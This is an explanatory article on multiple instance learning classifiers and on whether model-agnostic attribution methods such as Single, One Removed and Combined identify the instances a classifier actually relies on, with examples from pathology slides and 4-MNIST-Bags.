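# Model-agnostic explanations and whether they find the instances a classifier uses

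## Bags, key instances and explanations of a prediction

Multiple instance learning (MIL) is a branch of machine learning in which a model makes one prediction for a collection of inputs, called a *bag*. Each input in the bag is an *instance*. In the training data, each bag has a label but its instances do not. A trained model can therefore predict a bag's label correctly without anyone knowing which instances determined the prediction. Researchers have developed explanation methods to identify those instances. Many of these methods give the model altered bags and record how its output changes.

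Tissue slides are a common medical case. A scanner turns a stained section of tissue into an image of billions of pixels, which is too large for a neural network to process whole, so software cuts it into small patches. The slide is then the bag and the patches are its instances. According to *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024), such a bag usually contains more than 1,000 patches, and frequently more than 10,000. The slide has one label, such as the diagnosis. Labelling single patches would require a pathologist to outline the diseased regions by hand. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) gives the difficulty of obtaining such outlines as one reason for treating a medical image as a bag.

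### The standard assumption and its relaxations

Write a bag as $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_k\}$, where the number of instances $k$ may differ from bag to bag and their order carries no meaning. Suppose that each instance has a hidden label $y_i$, equal to 1 if the instance is positive and 0 if it is negative. Under the standard assumption of MIL, a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive:

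$$Y = \max\{y_1, \dots, y_k\}$$

Applied to slides, as in *WSD-MIL* (2025), the rule makes a slide positive if at least one patch is cancerous and negative otherwise.

In *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, Foulds and Frank trace the assumption to work by Dietterich and colleagues in 1997 on predicting whether a molecule smells of musk. A molecule can take many shapes, and chemists assumed that it smells of musk if and only if at least one shape binds to a certain target site. They could test the molecule but not each shape separately. Similarly, a bunch of keys opens a door if at least one key fits the lock, and someone who learns only which bunches work has to infer which keys fit.

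Under this rule, every instance in a negative bag is negative, but a positive label guarantees only that the bag contains at least one positive instance. Which instances are positive, and how many, remains unknown.

In their survey *Multiple Instance Learning*, Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016) point out that a classifier needs to find only one positive instance in a positive bag to classify the bag correctly, even if it misjudges all the others. In a negative bag, a single false positive is enough to make the bag's classification wrong. A classifier that wrongly marked 1% of the instances in every negative bag as positive would therefore misclassify all of those bags, despite being right about 99% of their instances. Accuracy on bags is thus a poor guide to accuracy on instances, and the instances a model relies on may differ from those that the labels would pick out.

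Many problems do not fit the standard assumption. Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, relaxed it in steps, which they explained partly with the same bunch of keys:

- In a *presence-based* problem the door has several different locks, and the bunch needs at least one key for each.
- In a *threshold-based* problem the door has several locks of the same type that must be open at once, so the bunch needs a minimum number of keys of each type.
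- In a *count-based* problem there is a maximum as well as a minimum. Their example is a company whose departments each work well only if the day brings neither too few orders nor too many.

The standard assumption is the presence-based problem with a single required concept. When two concepts are required, a negative bag can contain an instance of one of them, so a learner can no longer conclude that everything in a negative bag is irrelevant. Foulds and Frank illustrate this with pictures. A desert picture has sand and no water, an ocean picture has water and no sand, and a beach picture has both, so no single segment of a picture makes it a beach.

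Hense and colleagues describe further ways in which pathology departs from the standard assumption. A patch can be ambiguous by itself, because a benign high-grade adenoma and a malignant adenocarcinoma may look alike at that scale. A slide can also contain conflicting evidence, such as a strong immune response, which suggests longer survival, and an aggressive tumour pattern, which suggests shorter survival. A gene mutation may alter the tumour, its surroundings and the healthy tissue, so a reliable prediction has to consider all three together. The label need not be a class either. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) covers slides whose target is a continuous quantity or a survival time, as well as slides with a diagnosis. Hense and colleagues therefore assume that each instance has an evidence score instead of a hidden yes-or-no label. The score can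 be positive or negative and can depend on the rest of the bag.

### Key instances and the witness rate

A *key instance* is one that helps determine the bag's label under the rule that generated the data. Under the standard assumption, the key instances are the positive ones. Some authors, including Carbonneau and colleagues, call them witnesses.

Finding key instances is an older task than explaining neural networks. Liu, Wu and Zhou (2012), in *Key Instance Detection in Multi-Instance Learning*, observed that many applications need the labels of key instances as well as the label of the bag, and they formulated the search for key instances as a separate problem. Their method linked similar instances in a nearest-neighbour graph and let neighbours vote on each other's labels. It also predicted bag labels better than the MIL methods of the time. The task is still current, and the software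 package *milearn* (2025) generates artificial bags with known key instances so that users can check whether a model finds them. This check is seldom possible on real data because few MIL datasets come with instance labels.

The *witness rate* is the share of key instances in a bag. Carbonneau and colleagues compute it over positive bags only, but usage varies. For a set of colon cancer images in which the key patches contain epithelial cells, *Sparse Network Inversion for Key Instance Detection in Multiple Instance Learning* (Shin, Cho and colleagues, 2020) reports that 53.5% of the instances in positive bags are positive. *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Evers and Ramchurn, 2022) gives a witness rate of 27.47% for the same collection of images. The second figure is probably lower because it includes negative bags, which contain no key instances. About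 half of the bags are positive, so averaging in the negative ones would bring 53.5% down to roughly 27%.

Low witness rates make learning harder. If a model averages its instances, one tumour patch among 10,000 contributes a ten-thousandth of the average, so a positive slide looks almost the same as a negative one. *AINet* (2026) cites the extreme sparsity of tumour patches as a reason why useful representations of whole slides remain hard to learn.

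### How a classifier combines instances

A bag classifier has to accept bags of any size, and under the original formulation its answer must not depend on the order of the instances. Ilse and colleagues build on a theorem that any order-independent scoring function can take the form

$$S(X) = g\Big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big)$$

where $f$ transforms each instance separately and $g$ turns the combined result into a score for the bag. The main types of classifier differ in what $f$ produces and in how the results come together.

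In the most direct design, the network gives each instance a class score and then pools the scores by taking their maximum or mean. Each instance's score is visible, but the scorer is trained without instance labels, so these scores may be poor even when the pooled answer is good.

Alternatively, the network turns each instance into an *embedding*, a list of learned numerical features, and pools the embeddings into one description of the bag. A second network classifies that description. These models tend to predict bag labels better, but they don't score individual instances.

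Attention replaces the fixed maximum or mean with a weighted average of the embeddings, $z = \sum_i a_i h_i$, where $h_i$ is the embedding of instance $i$ and $a_i$ is its weight. A small trained network computes the weights, which sum to 1 within each bag. Ilse and colleagues hoped that large weights would mark the key instances, and in their examples the weights often did. Later researchers have questioned whether attention weights explain predictions.

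The remaining designs pass information between instances before pooling them. A graph neural network does this along connections between instances, while a transformer updates each instance's embedding using all the others. Some recent slide models instead use Mamba layers, whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of patches. Each patch's embedding then reflects its neighbours as well, so the model can represent combinations such as sand with water, but it is harder to tell what any one patch contributed.

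### Explaining a prediction from outside

These designs have little in common internally, which is the main argument for explanation methods that ignore the internals. A *post-hoc* method is applied after a model is trained and leaves the model unchanged. A *model-agnostic* method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the same method can explain both a graph network and a simple averaging model, and a user can compare the results.

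What such a method returns is a list of *attributions*, one number per instance. Early and colleagues define them as follows. Let $F$ be the classifier and $F_c(X)$ its output for class $c$ on the bag $X$. An explanation method takes the bag, the classifier and a class, and returns

$$\mathcal{I}(X, F, c) = \{\phi_1, \dots, \phi_k\}$$

Instance $i$ *supports* class $c$ if $\phi_i$ is above zero, meaning it raises the model's output for that class, and *refutes* the class if $\phi_i$ is below zero, meaning it lowers the output. The further $\phi_i$ is from zero, the more the instance affects the output. An instance can have a different attribution for each class.

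Software can colour each patch of a slide by its attribution and overlay the colours on the tissue as a heatmap. Pathologists and developers use these heatmaps to look for tissue patterns not previously linked to an outcome. They also use them to check models, since slide classifiers are prone to rely on scanning artefacts, staining differences or patient demographics instead of disease. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues note that people usually do both without testing whether the heatmap reflects what the model does.

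### Which instances, and for what class

Early and colleagues hold that an explanation of a bag prediction should show which instances are key and what class each of them supports or refutes. They call these the *which* question and the *what* question.

When there is only one positive class, finding the key instances also shows which class they support. Under the standard assumption, only positive instances are key, so the key patches on a cancer slide are evidence for cancer. A method that only scores how important each instance is, without reference to a class, is therefore enough.

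The two questions need separate answers when a bag contains instances of different classes. Some key instances then support one class and some another, and a list of important instances does not show which class each one supports. Having more classes in the dataset is not enough, as SIVAL, another dataset used by Early and colleagues, shows. It consists of photographs cut into about 30 segments each, with twelve objects as the positive classes. Each photograph shows at most one of these objects, so its key segments all support the same class.

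Hense and colleagues explained a classifier's mistake by tracing its output back through the model's layers. The classifier had wrongly predicted that human papillomavirus (HPV) was absent from a head and neck tumour. The heatmap showed evidence for the virus along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. A heatmap showing only importance would have marked both regions without explaining the mistake.

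For controlled tests Early and colleagues constructed a dataset in which the questions come apart by design. Ilse and colleagues had earlier made bags out of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and called a bag positive if it contained a 9, a digit that is easy to confuse with a 4 or a 7. The extended version, 4-MNIST-Bags, has four classes:

- class 1 if the bag contains an 8 but no 9
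- class 2 if it contains a 9 but no 8
- class 3 if it contains both
- class 0 if it contains neither

The rule has the same form as the beach example, with 8 and 9 in place of sand and water. Each bag holds about 30 digits, of which 8.04%, or two to three per bag, are key instances. The training set has 2,500 bags and the final test set has 1,000, with the bags divided evenly among the classes. The two sets share no digit images. Early and colleagues trained four types of classifier, which pooled scores, pooled embeddings, used attention or used a graph network. All four labelled about 97% of the test bags correctly.

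Because the rule is explicit, the right answer to the *what* question is known for every digit:

| Digit | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | refutes | supports | refutes | supports |
| 9 | refutes | refutes | supports | supports |
| any other | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral |

No digit supports class 0, because a bag belongs to that class only because it lacks certain digits. In a bag with one 8 and one 9, both digits are key and support the correct class, 3, but the 8 refutes class 2 and the 9 refutes class 1. Attention cannot show these differences because it gives each digit a single weight for all classes.

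Even the table simplifies the rule, because whether an 8 counts towards class 1 or class 3 depends on another instance in the bag. Adding an 8 to a bag with neither an 8 nor a 9 changes the label from class 0 to class 1. Adding it to a bag with a 9 but no 8 changes the label from class 2 to class 3.

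## What it means for a classifier to use an instance

The table above gives the right answer for each digit under the rule that generated the bags. A classifier trained on those bags may follow a different rule, even if it labels almost all of them correctly. "Which instances matter?" can therefore mean either which instances determine the label or which instances change the classifier's output.

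### Two kinds of ground truth

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth for an explanation. The first is the set of features responsible for the label in the process that generated the data. In multiple instance learning (MIL), these are the key instances. The second is the set of features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Explanation methods usually aim to identify the second set, since their purpose is to describe the classifier.

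Suppose a hospital marks its cancerous slides with ink before scanning them, and a classifier learns to detect the ink. A heatmap that highlights the tumour correctly locates the disease but misidentifies what the classifier uses. A pathologist would probably prefer it to a heatmap that highlights the ink, which doesn't locate the disease. But only the ink heatmap shows what the classifier uses, and therefore that it will fail on unmarked slides.

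Even a model with 100% accuracy on a dataset may not have learned the process that produced the labels. *AttributionLab* (2023) bases this point on the Rashomon effect, the fact that very different models can fit the same data equally well. The four classifiers trained on 4-MNIST-Bags may well have learned the rule about 8s and 9s, but their accuracy does not prove it.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that the two kinds of ground truth can differ, using a model simple enough to inspect. They trained a linear model to predict whether a person would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then calculated how much credit body mass index (BMI) would get, although the model never received it.

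They measured credit with Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average marginal effect on the output over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Calculating it requires the model's output when some inputs are missing, and there are two common ways to fill them in. The *interventional* way draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. BMI then gets a value of zero, because changing it cannot affect the model's output. The *observational* way draws values that tend to occur with the known ones. A high BMI suggests a large waist, so knowing a person's BMI changes the model's expected output, and BMI gets credit.

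Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know what the bank's model responds to. In a test on peer-to-peer loans, they replaced each applicant's features with average values, in the order ranked by the attributions. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. However, the test changes features without regard to their correlations, so it suits the interventional method.

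A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the cells rather than the model. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to correlated genes that the model had left out.

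A method that cannot query the model cannot choose between being true to the model and being true to the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) estimates attributions from only a dataset and the model's predictions, so it aims only to be true to the data. Methods that query a bag classifier can aim to be true to the classifier. They also avoid part of the dilemma because the classifier accepts bags of any size, so they can remove an instance without making up a replacement.

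### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, from its *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people. Researchers often conflate the two.

An explanation can be convincing or faithful without being both. One example is a system that learns from human-written justifications and then writes its own for each of a model's predictions. Its texts may sound convincing, but nothing guarantees that they describe how the model reached its prediction. This is most dangerous when someone acts on such a text. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend will misunderstand the basis for the prediction, with legal consequences.

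An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations more and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words were unrelated to the model's reasoning.

They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of an explanation or human labels. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Human labels record what the model *should* have used, so an accurate explanation of a mistaken prediction would score badly because it shows the mistake.

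In MIL, scoring explanations against labelled key instances measures faithfulness only to the extent that the classifier relies on those instances. One way to avoid this problem is to build models so that the researcher knows in advance which instances they rely on.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is simpler than the model and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and adds that a check must be able to refute the explanation. A method fails such a check if randomising the model's weights leaves its explanations unchanged.

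### A test that exposes the wrong rule

In *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, Raff and Holt (2023) devised a test of whether a classifier follows the standard MIL assumption. They call it an algorithmic unit test, after the small checks programmers run on software. They train the classifier on data that two rules fit equally well, one of which breaks the assumption, and then test it on data changed so that the two rules give opposite answers.

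Each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Background instances have numbers scattered around 0 and appear in every bag. Key instances are somewhat different: their numbers either vary more widely or centre on 1. A positive bag contains between one and four of them. Raff and Holt also add a "poison" instance, whose numbers all lie close to −10, so that a model can recognise it very easily. It moves between training and testing:

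| Bag | In training | In testing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | background and poison | background |
| Positive | background and key instances | background, key instances and poison |

Under the standard assumption, only a key instance can make a bag positive, so the poison instance is irrelevant. A model that has learned this rule does equally well in training and testing. But the training bags also fit an easier rule, that a bag is positive if it contains *no* poison, and a model that has learned that rule gets every test bag wrong.

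Raff and Holt measure this with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive bag a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing, because it has then learned a rule that tends to rank negative test bags above positive ones. Leaving the poison out of the test bags would reveal less, because a model following the easier rule would call every bag positive, and its AUC of about 0.5 would look like guessing.

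They trained each neural network on 100,000 bags and tested it on 10,000:

| Model | How it combines instances | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | maximum of instance scores | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL | inferred label for each instance | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net | combined features, then a classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | weighted average, then a classifier | 1.000 | 0.000 |
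| GNN-MIL | graph neural network | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL | transformer | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Raff and Holt count the last five, which are among the most prominent deep MIL models, as failures. Four of them failed as completely as possible. The Hopfield model is a weaker case because it never learned the training task and scored close to chance. The attention model is by Ilse and colleagues.

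mi-Net passes because of its design. Adding an instance to a bag can raise the maximum score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it, so no instance can turn a positive bag negative. MI-Net, which differs in name only by its capitals, has no such limit. Dhrubo, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning*, trace the failures to a shared feature of the failing models: an unconstrained layer after pooling, which is free to treat anything in the pooled description as evidence against the positive class. They find the same feature in many later models.

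Their own model, VSA-MIL, compares instances with a set of learned concepts and passes all of Raff and Holt's tests. They compared it with DSMIL, which they consider invalid because it can violate the assumption. DSMIL had the higher AUC on lymph-node slides from CAMELYON16 (0.894 against 0.856), while VSA-MIL had the higher AUC on prostate slides from PANDA (0.934 against 0.872). Comparing accuracy would therefore not show which model satisfies the assumption.

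Raff and Holt stress that passing the test does not prove that a model is correct. An older method called SIL gives every instance its bag's label, which ignores the MIL assumption, yet it passed with a test AUC of 0.998. A model could also mix the two rules and still score above 0.5.

A second test by Raff and Holt uses the same moving poison instance but requires two different kinds of key instance in every positive bag, like the sand and water in the beach pictures. Attention pooling reached a test AUC of 1.000, while mi-Net fell from 0.999 in training to 0.000 in testing. Attention pooling therefore relied on the poison in the first dataset but not in the second. Its design allows either rule, so only examining the trained model can show which one it follows.

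### When the evidence is an absence

The models that failed the first test classified a bag as positive because something was missing from it. Explanations that score the instances in the bag cannot show this.

A classifier that follows the easier rule exactly outputs $F(X) = 1$ if bag $X$ contains no poison and $F(X) = 0$ otherwise. An explanation method can pass this classifier any *coalition*, meaning a subset of a bag's instances presented as a smaller bag. A positive training bag contains no poison, so none of its coalitions do either, and the output is 1 every time. A method that compares outputs on coalitions therefore has to give every instance in the bag an attribution of zero.

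Those zeros are accurate because no instance in the bag affects the output, but they don't explain the prediction. An explanation that highlighted the key instances would match the labels perfectly and look more informative, but it would wrongly imply that the classifier uses those instances.

Someone could find the real reason by adding a poison instance to the bag and watching the output fall to 0, but they would have to guess what is missing. They could also explain a negative training bag, where removing the poison instance raises the output to 1, so the explanation marks that instance as strong evidence against the positive class. This second method requires a collection in which some bags contain a poison instance.

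A classifier is sometimes right to rely on the absence of an instance. It has to respond to absences to recognise class 1 of 4-MNIST-Bags, which excludes 9s, or to apply the maximum count in a count-based problem. When the standard assumption holds, Raff and Holt regard this reliance as a security and safety risk. An attacker could hide a malicious program from a detector by adding harmless content, and a cancer classifier could learn to depend on the absence of something unrelated to cancer.

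### Sufficient and necessary instances

Even when a classifier relies only on instances that are present, "using" an instance can mean that it is enough for the prediction or that the prediction depends on it. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, define both for subsets of a bag. Let $S$ be a subset of bag $X$, and let $X \setminus S$ be the bag without it. For a chosen class $c$, the subset is *sufficient* if the classifier's output on $S$ alone stays within a tolerance $\delta_s$ of its output on the full bag:

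$$|F_c(S) - F_c(X)| \le \delta_s$$

It is *necessary* if removing it changes the output by at least $\delta_n$:

$$|F_c(X \setminus S) - F_c(X)| \ge \delta_n$$

Consider a classifier that outputs 1 if a bag contains an 8 and 0 if it does not. Give it a bag with two 8s, a 3 and a 5, and set $\delta_s$ to 0.05 and $\delta_n$ to 0.5:

| Subset | Output on the subset alone | Output without the subset | Sufficient? | Necessary? |
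|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Second 8 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| Both 8s | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| The 3 and the 5 | 0 | 1 | no | no |

Either 8 is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. Removing one 8 leaves the prediction unchanged, as does removing the 3. If an instance had to be necessary to count as used, the classifier would use no single digit in the bag.

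An instance can also be necessary without being sufficient. In a bag with one 8 and one 9, a classifier that detects class 3 of 4-MNIST-Bags needs both digits. Li and Su make the same point about slides, where a region may matter only in combination with tissue elsewhere.

A subset of instances is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, and sufficient if it preserves the prediction on its own. If both definitions use the same threshold for what counts as a change, a subset is necessary exactly when the rest of the bag is insufficient. The whole bag is always sufficient, so a sufficient subset is informative only if it is small.

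### Redundant evidence on tissue slides

Real slides often resemble the bag with two 8s, since a tumour may cover hundreds of similar-looking patches. Li and Su looked for this redundancy in BRACS, a collection of breast tissue slides with seven categories of lesion. They used an attention classifier of the kind Ilse and colleagues introduced. They counted a subset of patches as sufficient if the classifier predicted the same class from it and the predicted probability fell by no more than 0.05. They searched each slide repeatedly for sufficient subsets with no patches in common.

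With subsets of 8 patches, 72.67% of the slides had at least two separate sufficient subsets and 50.35% had at least three, with an average of 2.23 per slide. In a control with random subsets of 8, only 0.38% of slides had two sufficient ones, so the redundancy is not explained by any few patches being enough. The share of slides with at least two sufficient subsets fell to 51.07% for subsets of 16 patches and 29.00% for subsets of 32, probably because larger subsets use up more of the relevant tissue and leave less for a second one. The percentages varied considerably between repetitions, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for the 72.67%.

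Li and Su then tested how well attention picks out the evidence, using nine types of classifier on nine datasets. They measured performance with Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the classes equally. Five of the datasets have survival times as targets, which they scored by how well the model ranks patients' risk. Keeping only the patches with the most attention lowered the average score by 0.078, while removing those patches lowered it by only 0.033. So the highlighted patches were not quite enough by themselves, and the classifiers performed almost as well without them.

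The classifiers may have relied on the removed patches even though removing them lowered the score only slightly, because they could then have found similar evidence elsewhere, as with the second 8. Keeping only random patches lowered the score by 0.180, so the patches with the most attention carried more information than a random selection.

Macro-F1 also measures sufficiency and necessity indirectly. Their definitions compare a classifier's output on part of a bag with its output on the whole bag, whereas Macro-F1 compares predictions with the correct labels. If removing instances corrects one mistake and causes another, the score may hardly change even though two predictions have.

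### Whether the used instances form one set

Most BRACS slides have two separate sufficient subsets, so no single small set can be called *the* instances the classifier uses. Several responses are possible, and they give different answers for the same bag.

One option is to count only instances that are individually necessary. This gives a unique set, but the set is empty for the bag with two 8s. Another option is to count every instance that belongs to at least one *minimal* sufficient subset, meaning a sufficient subset that stops being sufficient if any instance is removed. Both 8s then count, and the 3 and the 5 do not. This set is also unique and matches the intuitive answer, but it doesn't show whether the classifier needs both 8s or only one.

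Listing the minimal sufficient subsets separately would preserve that information, but the list can become very long. If a classifier needs any two tumour patches and a slide has 100 of them, there are 4,950 minimal sufficient pairs. A pathologist could not read them all, but a description such as "any two of these patches" would cover them.

Shapley values divide the credit among the instances instead of selecting a set. Whichever 8 enters the bag first raises the output from 0 to 1, and each 8 comes before the other in half of the possible orders, so each gets 0.5. The 3 and the 5 get 0. The result is unique and treats identical instances alike, but it again doesn't show whether one 8 is enough or both are needed.

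Changing the classifier can also make its evidence less redundant. Li and Su's method, GCE-MIL, trains the classifier together with a component that selects patches. Keeping only the selected patches raised the average score by 0.004, and removing them lowered it by 0.176. Among the failures Li and Su examined, however, selections that were not necessary outnumbered those that were not sufficient in most datasets. They attribute this to redundant evidence in the remaining tissue.

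*ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026) goes further by penalising the classifier whenever the unselected patches still support the correct class. On lung cancer slides with about 6,000 patches each, an average of about 8 patches was enough to give the correct class a probability of 90%, and the unselected patches gave it a probability close to zero. Without the penalty, the model selected most of the slide, and the unselected patches gave the correct class a probability of 41.4%. These results describe the retrained classifiers, so they cannot show what an existing classifier relies on. Training a classifier to disregard the rest of a slide may also make it ignore signs of disease there.

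A last response is to look inside the classifier. If it takes the maximum of its instance scores, its output comes from whichever 8 has the higher score, and the other 8 would determine the output only if the first were removed. In that sense it uses one particular digit. A second classifier could instead count the 8s and check that there is at least one. It would take both digits into account, yet give the same output as the first classifier for every possible bag.

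A model-agnostic method has access only to those outputs, so it must explain both classifiers in the same way. This is acceptable if we assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption as a premise behind existing tests of faithfulness and leave open whether it is true. Someone who rejects it will want to know which 8 the first classifier selected, and querying the classifier from outside cannot reveal that.

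## Scoring instances by isolating or removing them

A user can query a bag classifier about one instance by passing it that instance alone or the rest of the bag without it. Early and colleagues turned these two queries into attribution methods called *Single* and *One Removed*. Their third method, *Combined*, averages the two. All three assume that instances act independently, so they work best when each instance has the same effect whatever else is in the bag.

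### The three methods

Single uses the classifier's output for class $c$ on a bag that contains only $x_i$:

$$\phi_i = F_c(\{x_i\})$$

One Removed deletes $x_i$ from the full bag and measures how far the output falls:

$$\phi_i = F_c(X) - F_c(X \setminus \{x_i\})$$

Combined takes the mean of these two numbers:

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[F_c(\{x_i\}) + F_c(X) - F_c(X \setminus \{x_i\})\big]$$

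Single needs $k$ calls to the model. One Removed needs $k + 1$, because it also needs the output for the full bag, and Combined needs $2k + 1$. Each call returns the outputs for all classes, so scoring the instances for more classes needs no extra calls.

On a slide with 10,000 patches, each call contains one patch in Single and 9,999 in One Removed, so Single processes 10,000 patches in total and One Removed processes about 100 million. Software can compute each patch's embedding once and reuse it, but the classifier still has to combine the embeddings again in every call. This extra computation is probably why Hense and colleagues, whose bags held up to 24,000 patches, considered Single the only feasible method that works by altering the bag.

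One Removed can show that an instance refutes a class, because the attribution is negative if the output rises when $x_i$ is removed from the bag. Single cannot show this when the output is a probability, since probabilities are never negative. A Single score near zero may mean that the instance is either irrelevant to the class or evidence against it. Combined is negative only if the One Removed score is negative enough to outweigh the Single score.

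Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found this limit on breast cancer slides. Their model predicted a score for homologous recombination deficiency, a defect in how tumour cells repair DNA. Both Single and a method that traces the output back through the network's layers highlighted the same part of the tumour as evidence for a high score. The tracing method also divided the rest of the slide into a small area of evidence against a high score and a larger irrelevant area. Single's heatmap did not distinguish these two areas, even though the model's output was a difference from a clinical cut-off and could be negative.

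What the scores mean also depends on how the classifier pools its instances. Suppose it gives each instance a score $s_i$ and outputs the maximum or the mean of these scores. Single then recovers $s_i$ exactly, because the maximum or mean of one number is that number. One Removed behaves differently in the two cases. Under maximum pooling, only an instance with the highest score can receive anything, and it receives its lead over the runner-up. Under mean pooling, a little algebra gives

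$$\phi_i = \frac{s_i - F_c(X)}{k - 1}$$

so One Removed ranks the instances exactly as Single does, but every instance with a below-average score gets a negative attribution. An irrelevant patch with a score of 0 therefore appears to refute cancer on a positive slide, because it dilutes the average. That is a correct description of the model, but a pathologist could easily mistake it for a sign of healthy tissue.

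### Deleting an input or replacing it

These methods belong to a large family. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods that simulate removing features and record the effect on a model. One of them, *occlusion*, sets part of an image to zero and measures the change in the output, as One Removed does with an instance. The method most similar to Single trains a separate model on each feature alone. The paper connects the whole family to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one respect.

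For most models it is hard to produce two such cases. A model with a fixed-size input needs a value for every feature, so the user has to replace the missing one. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) lists a fixed baseline value as an alternative to the interventional and observational sampling that Chen and colleagues compared. Interventional sampling can create unrealistic inputs, while observational sampling requires a more complicated and error-prone estimate. Blurring part of an image is another option, but *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that it fails to remove large objects such as mountains.

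Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much replacement distorts predictions. They blacked out square patches of photographs and gave them to a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. When they blacked out half of each photograph at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions were already largely unrelated to the photograph when a quarter of the image was black.

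Jain and colleagues compared this network with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as separate units called tokens. This let the researchers delete a region's tokens without replacing them. The transformer usually kept its original prediction even after the researchers deleted large parts of the image.

The distortion also affects attributions. Jain and colleagues tested LIME, which scores image regions by switching them on and off, using eight different colours for the "off" state. For the convolutional network, LIME's highest-ranked regions under different colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. The transformer's explanations could not depend on the colour, because its regions were removed by deleting tokens. Retraining the convolutional network on images with missing patches reduced the distortion, but an explanation of the retrained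 network does not explain the original one. The problem extends beyond images. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) attributes erratic predictions and unstable scores to zeroed embeddings and placeholder tokens as well as black pixels.

Bag classifiers avoid these problems because they can still process a bag after instances are deleted from it. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue for this reason that removing patches keeps the input within the range the model can handle.

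Even a method that replaces pixels can delete instances. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) explain slide classifiers by covering regions with coarse blocks of their average colour. The software that prepares the slide filters out patches without tissue. This filter usually discards fully covered patches too, so they never reach the classifier.

### Very small bags

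A classifier can accept bags of any size without having learned to classify bags of every size. The training bags in 4-MNIST-Bags have sizes drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a variance of 2, so nearly all of them contain between 26 and 34 digits. One Removed reduces a bag of 30 digits to 29, which is well within that range, but Single reduces it to one digit, and training does not ensure that the classifier applies the same rule to a bag that small.

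With attention pooling, an instance that is alone in its bag always has a weight of 1, but in the full bag its weight may be close to zero. Single can therefore give a high score to an instance that has almost no influence on the actual prediction.

Single failed on a slide that Hense and colleagues' classifier had wrongly labelled as free of human papillomavirus. The prediction score for the whole slide was close to 0, yet the Single scores of its patches all lay between 0.95 and 0.97. A heatmap of these scores is almost uniform and cannot explain the prediction. Hense and colleagues saw the same thing on various other slides and suggest that single-patch bags may not be informative for this task. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the classifier needs several patches together or behaves oddly when given only one. However, Single was among the most faithful methods in the later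 benchmark by Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues.

### A bag with one 8 and one 9

An ideal classifier separates the logic of the methods from the problem of unfamiliar bags. Suppose that it follows the 4-MNIST-Bags rule exactly for bags of any size, with an output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bag {8, 9, 3} belongs to class 3 because it contains both an 8 and a 9. The methods give these attributions:

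| Class explained | Digit | Single | One Removed | Combined | Role under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | supports |
| Class 3 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | supports |
| Class 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| Class 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | supports |
| Class 1 | 9 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | refutes |
| Class 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | neutral |
| Class 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refutes |
| Class 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refutes |
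| Class 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | neutral |

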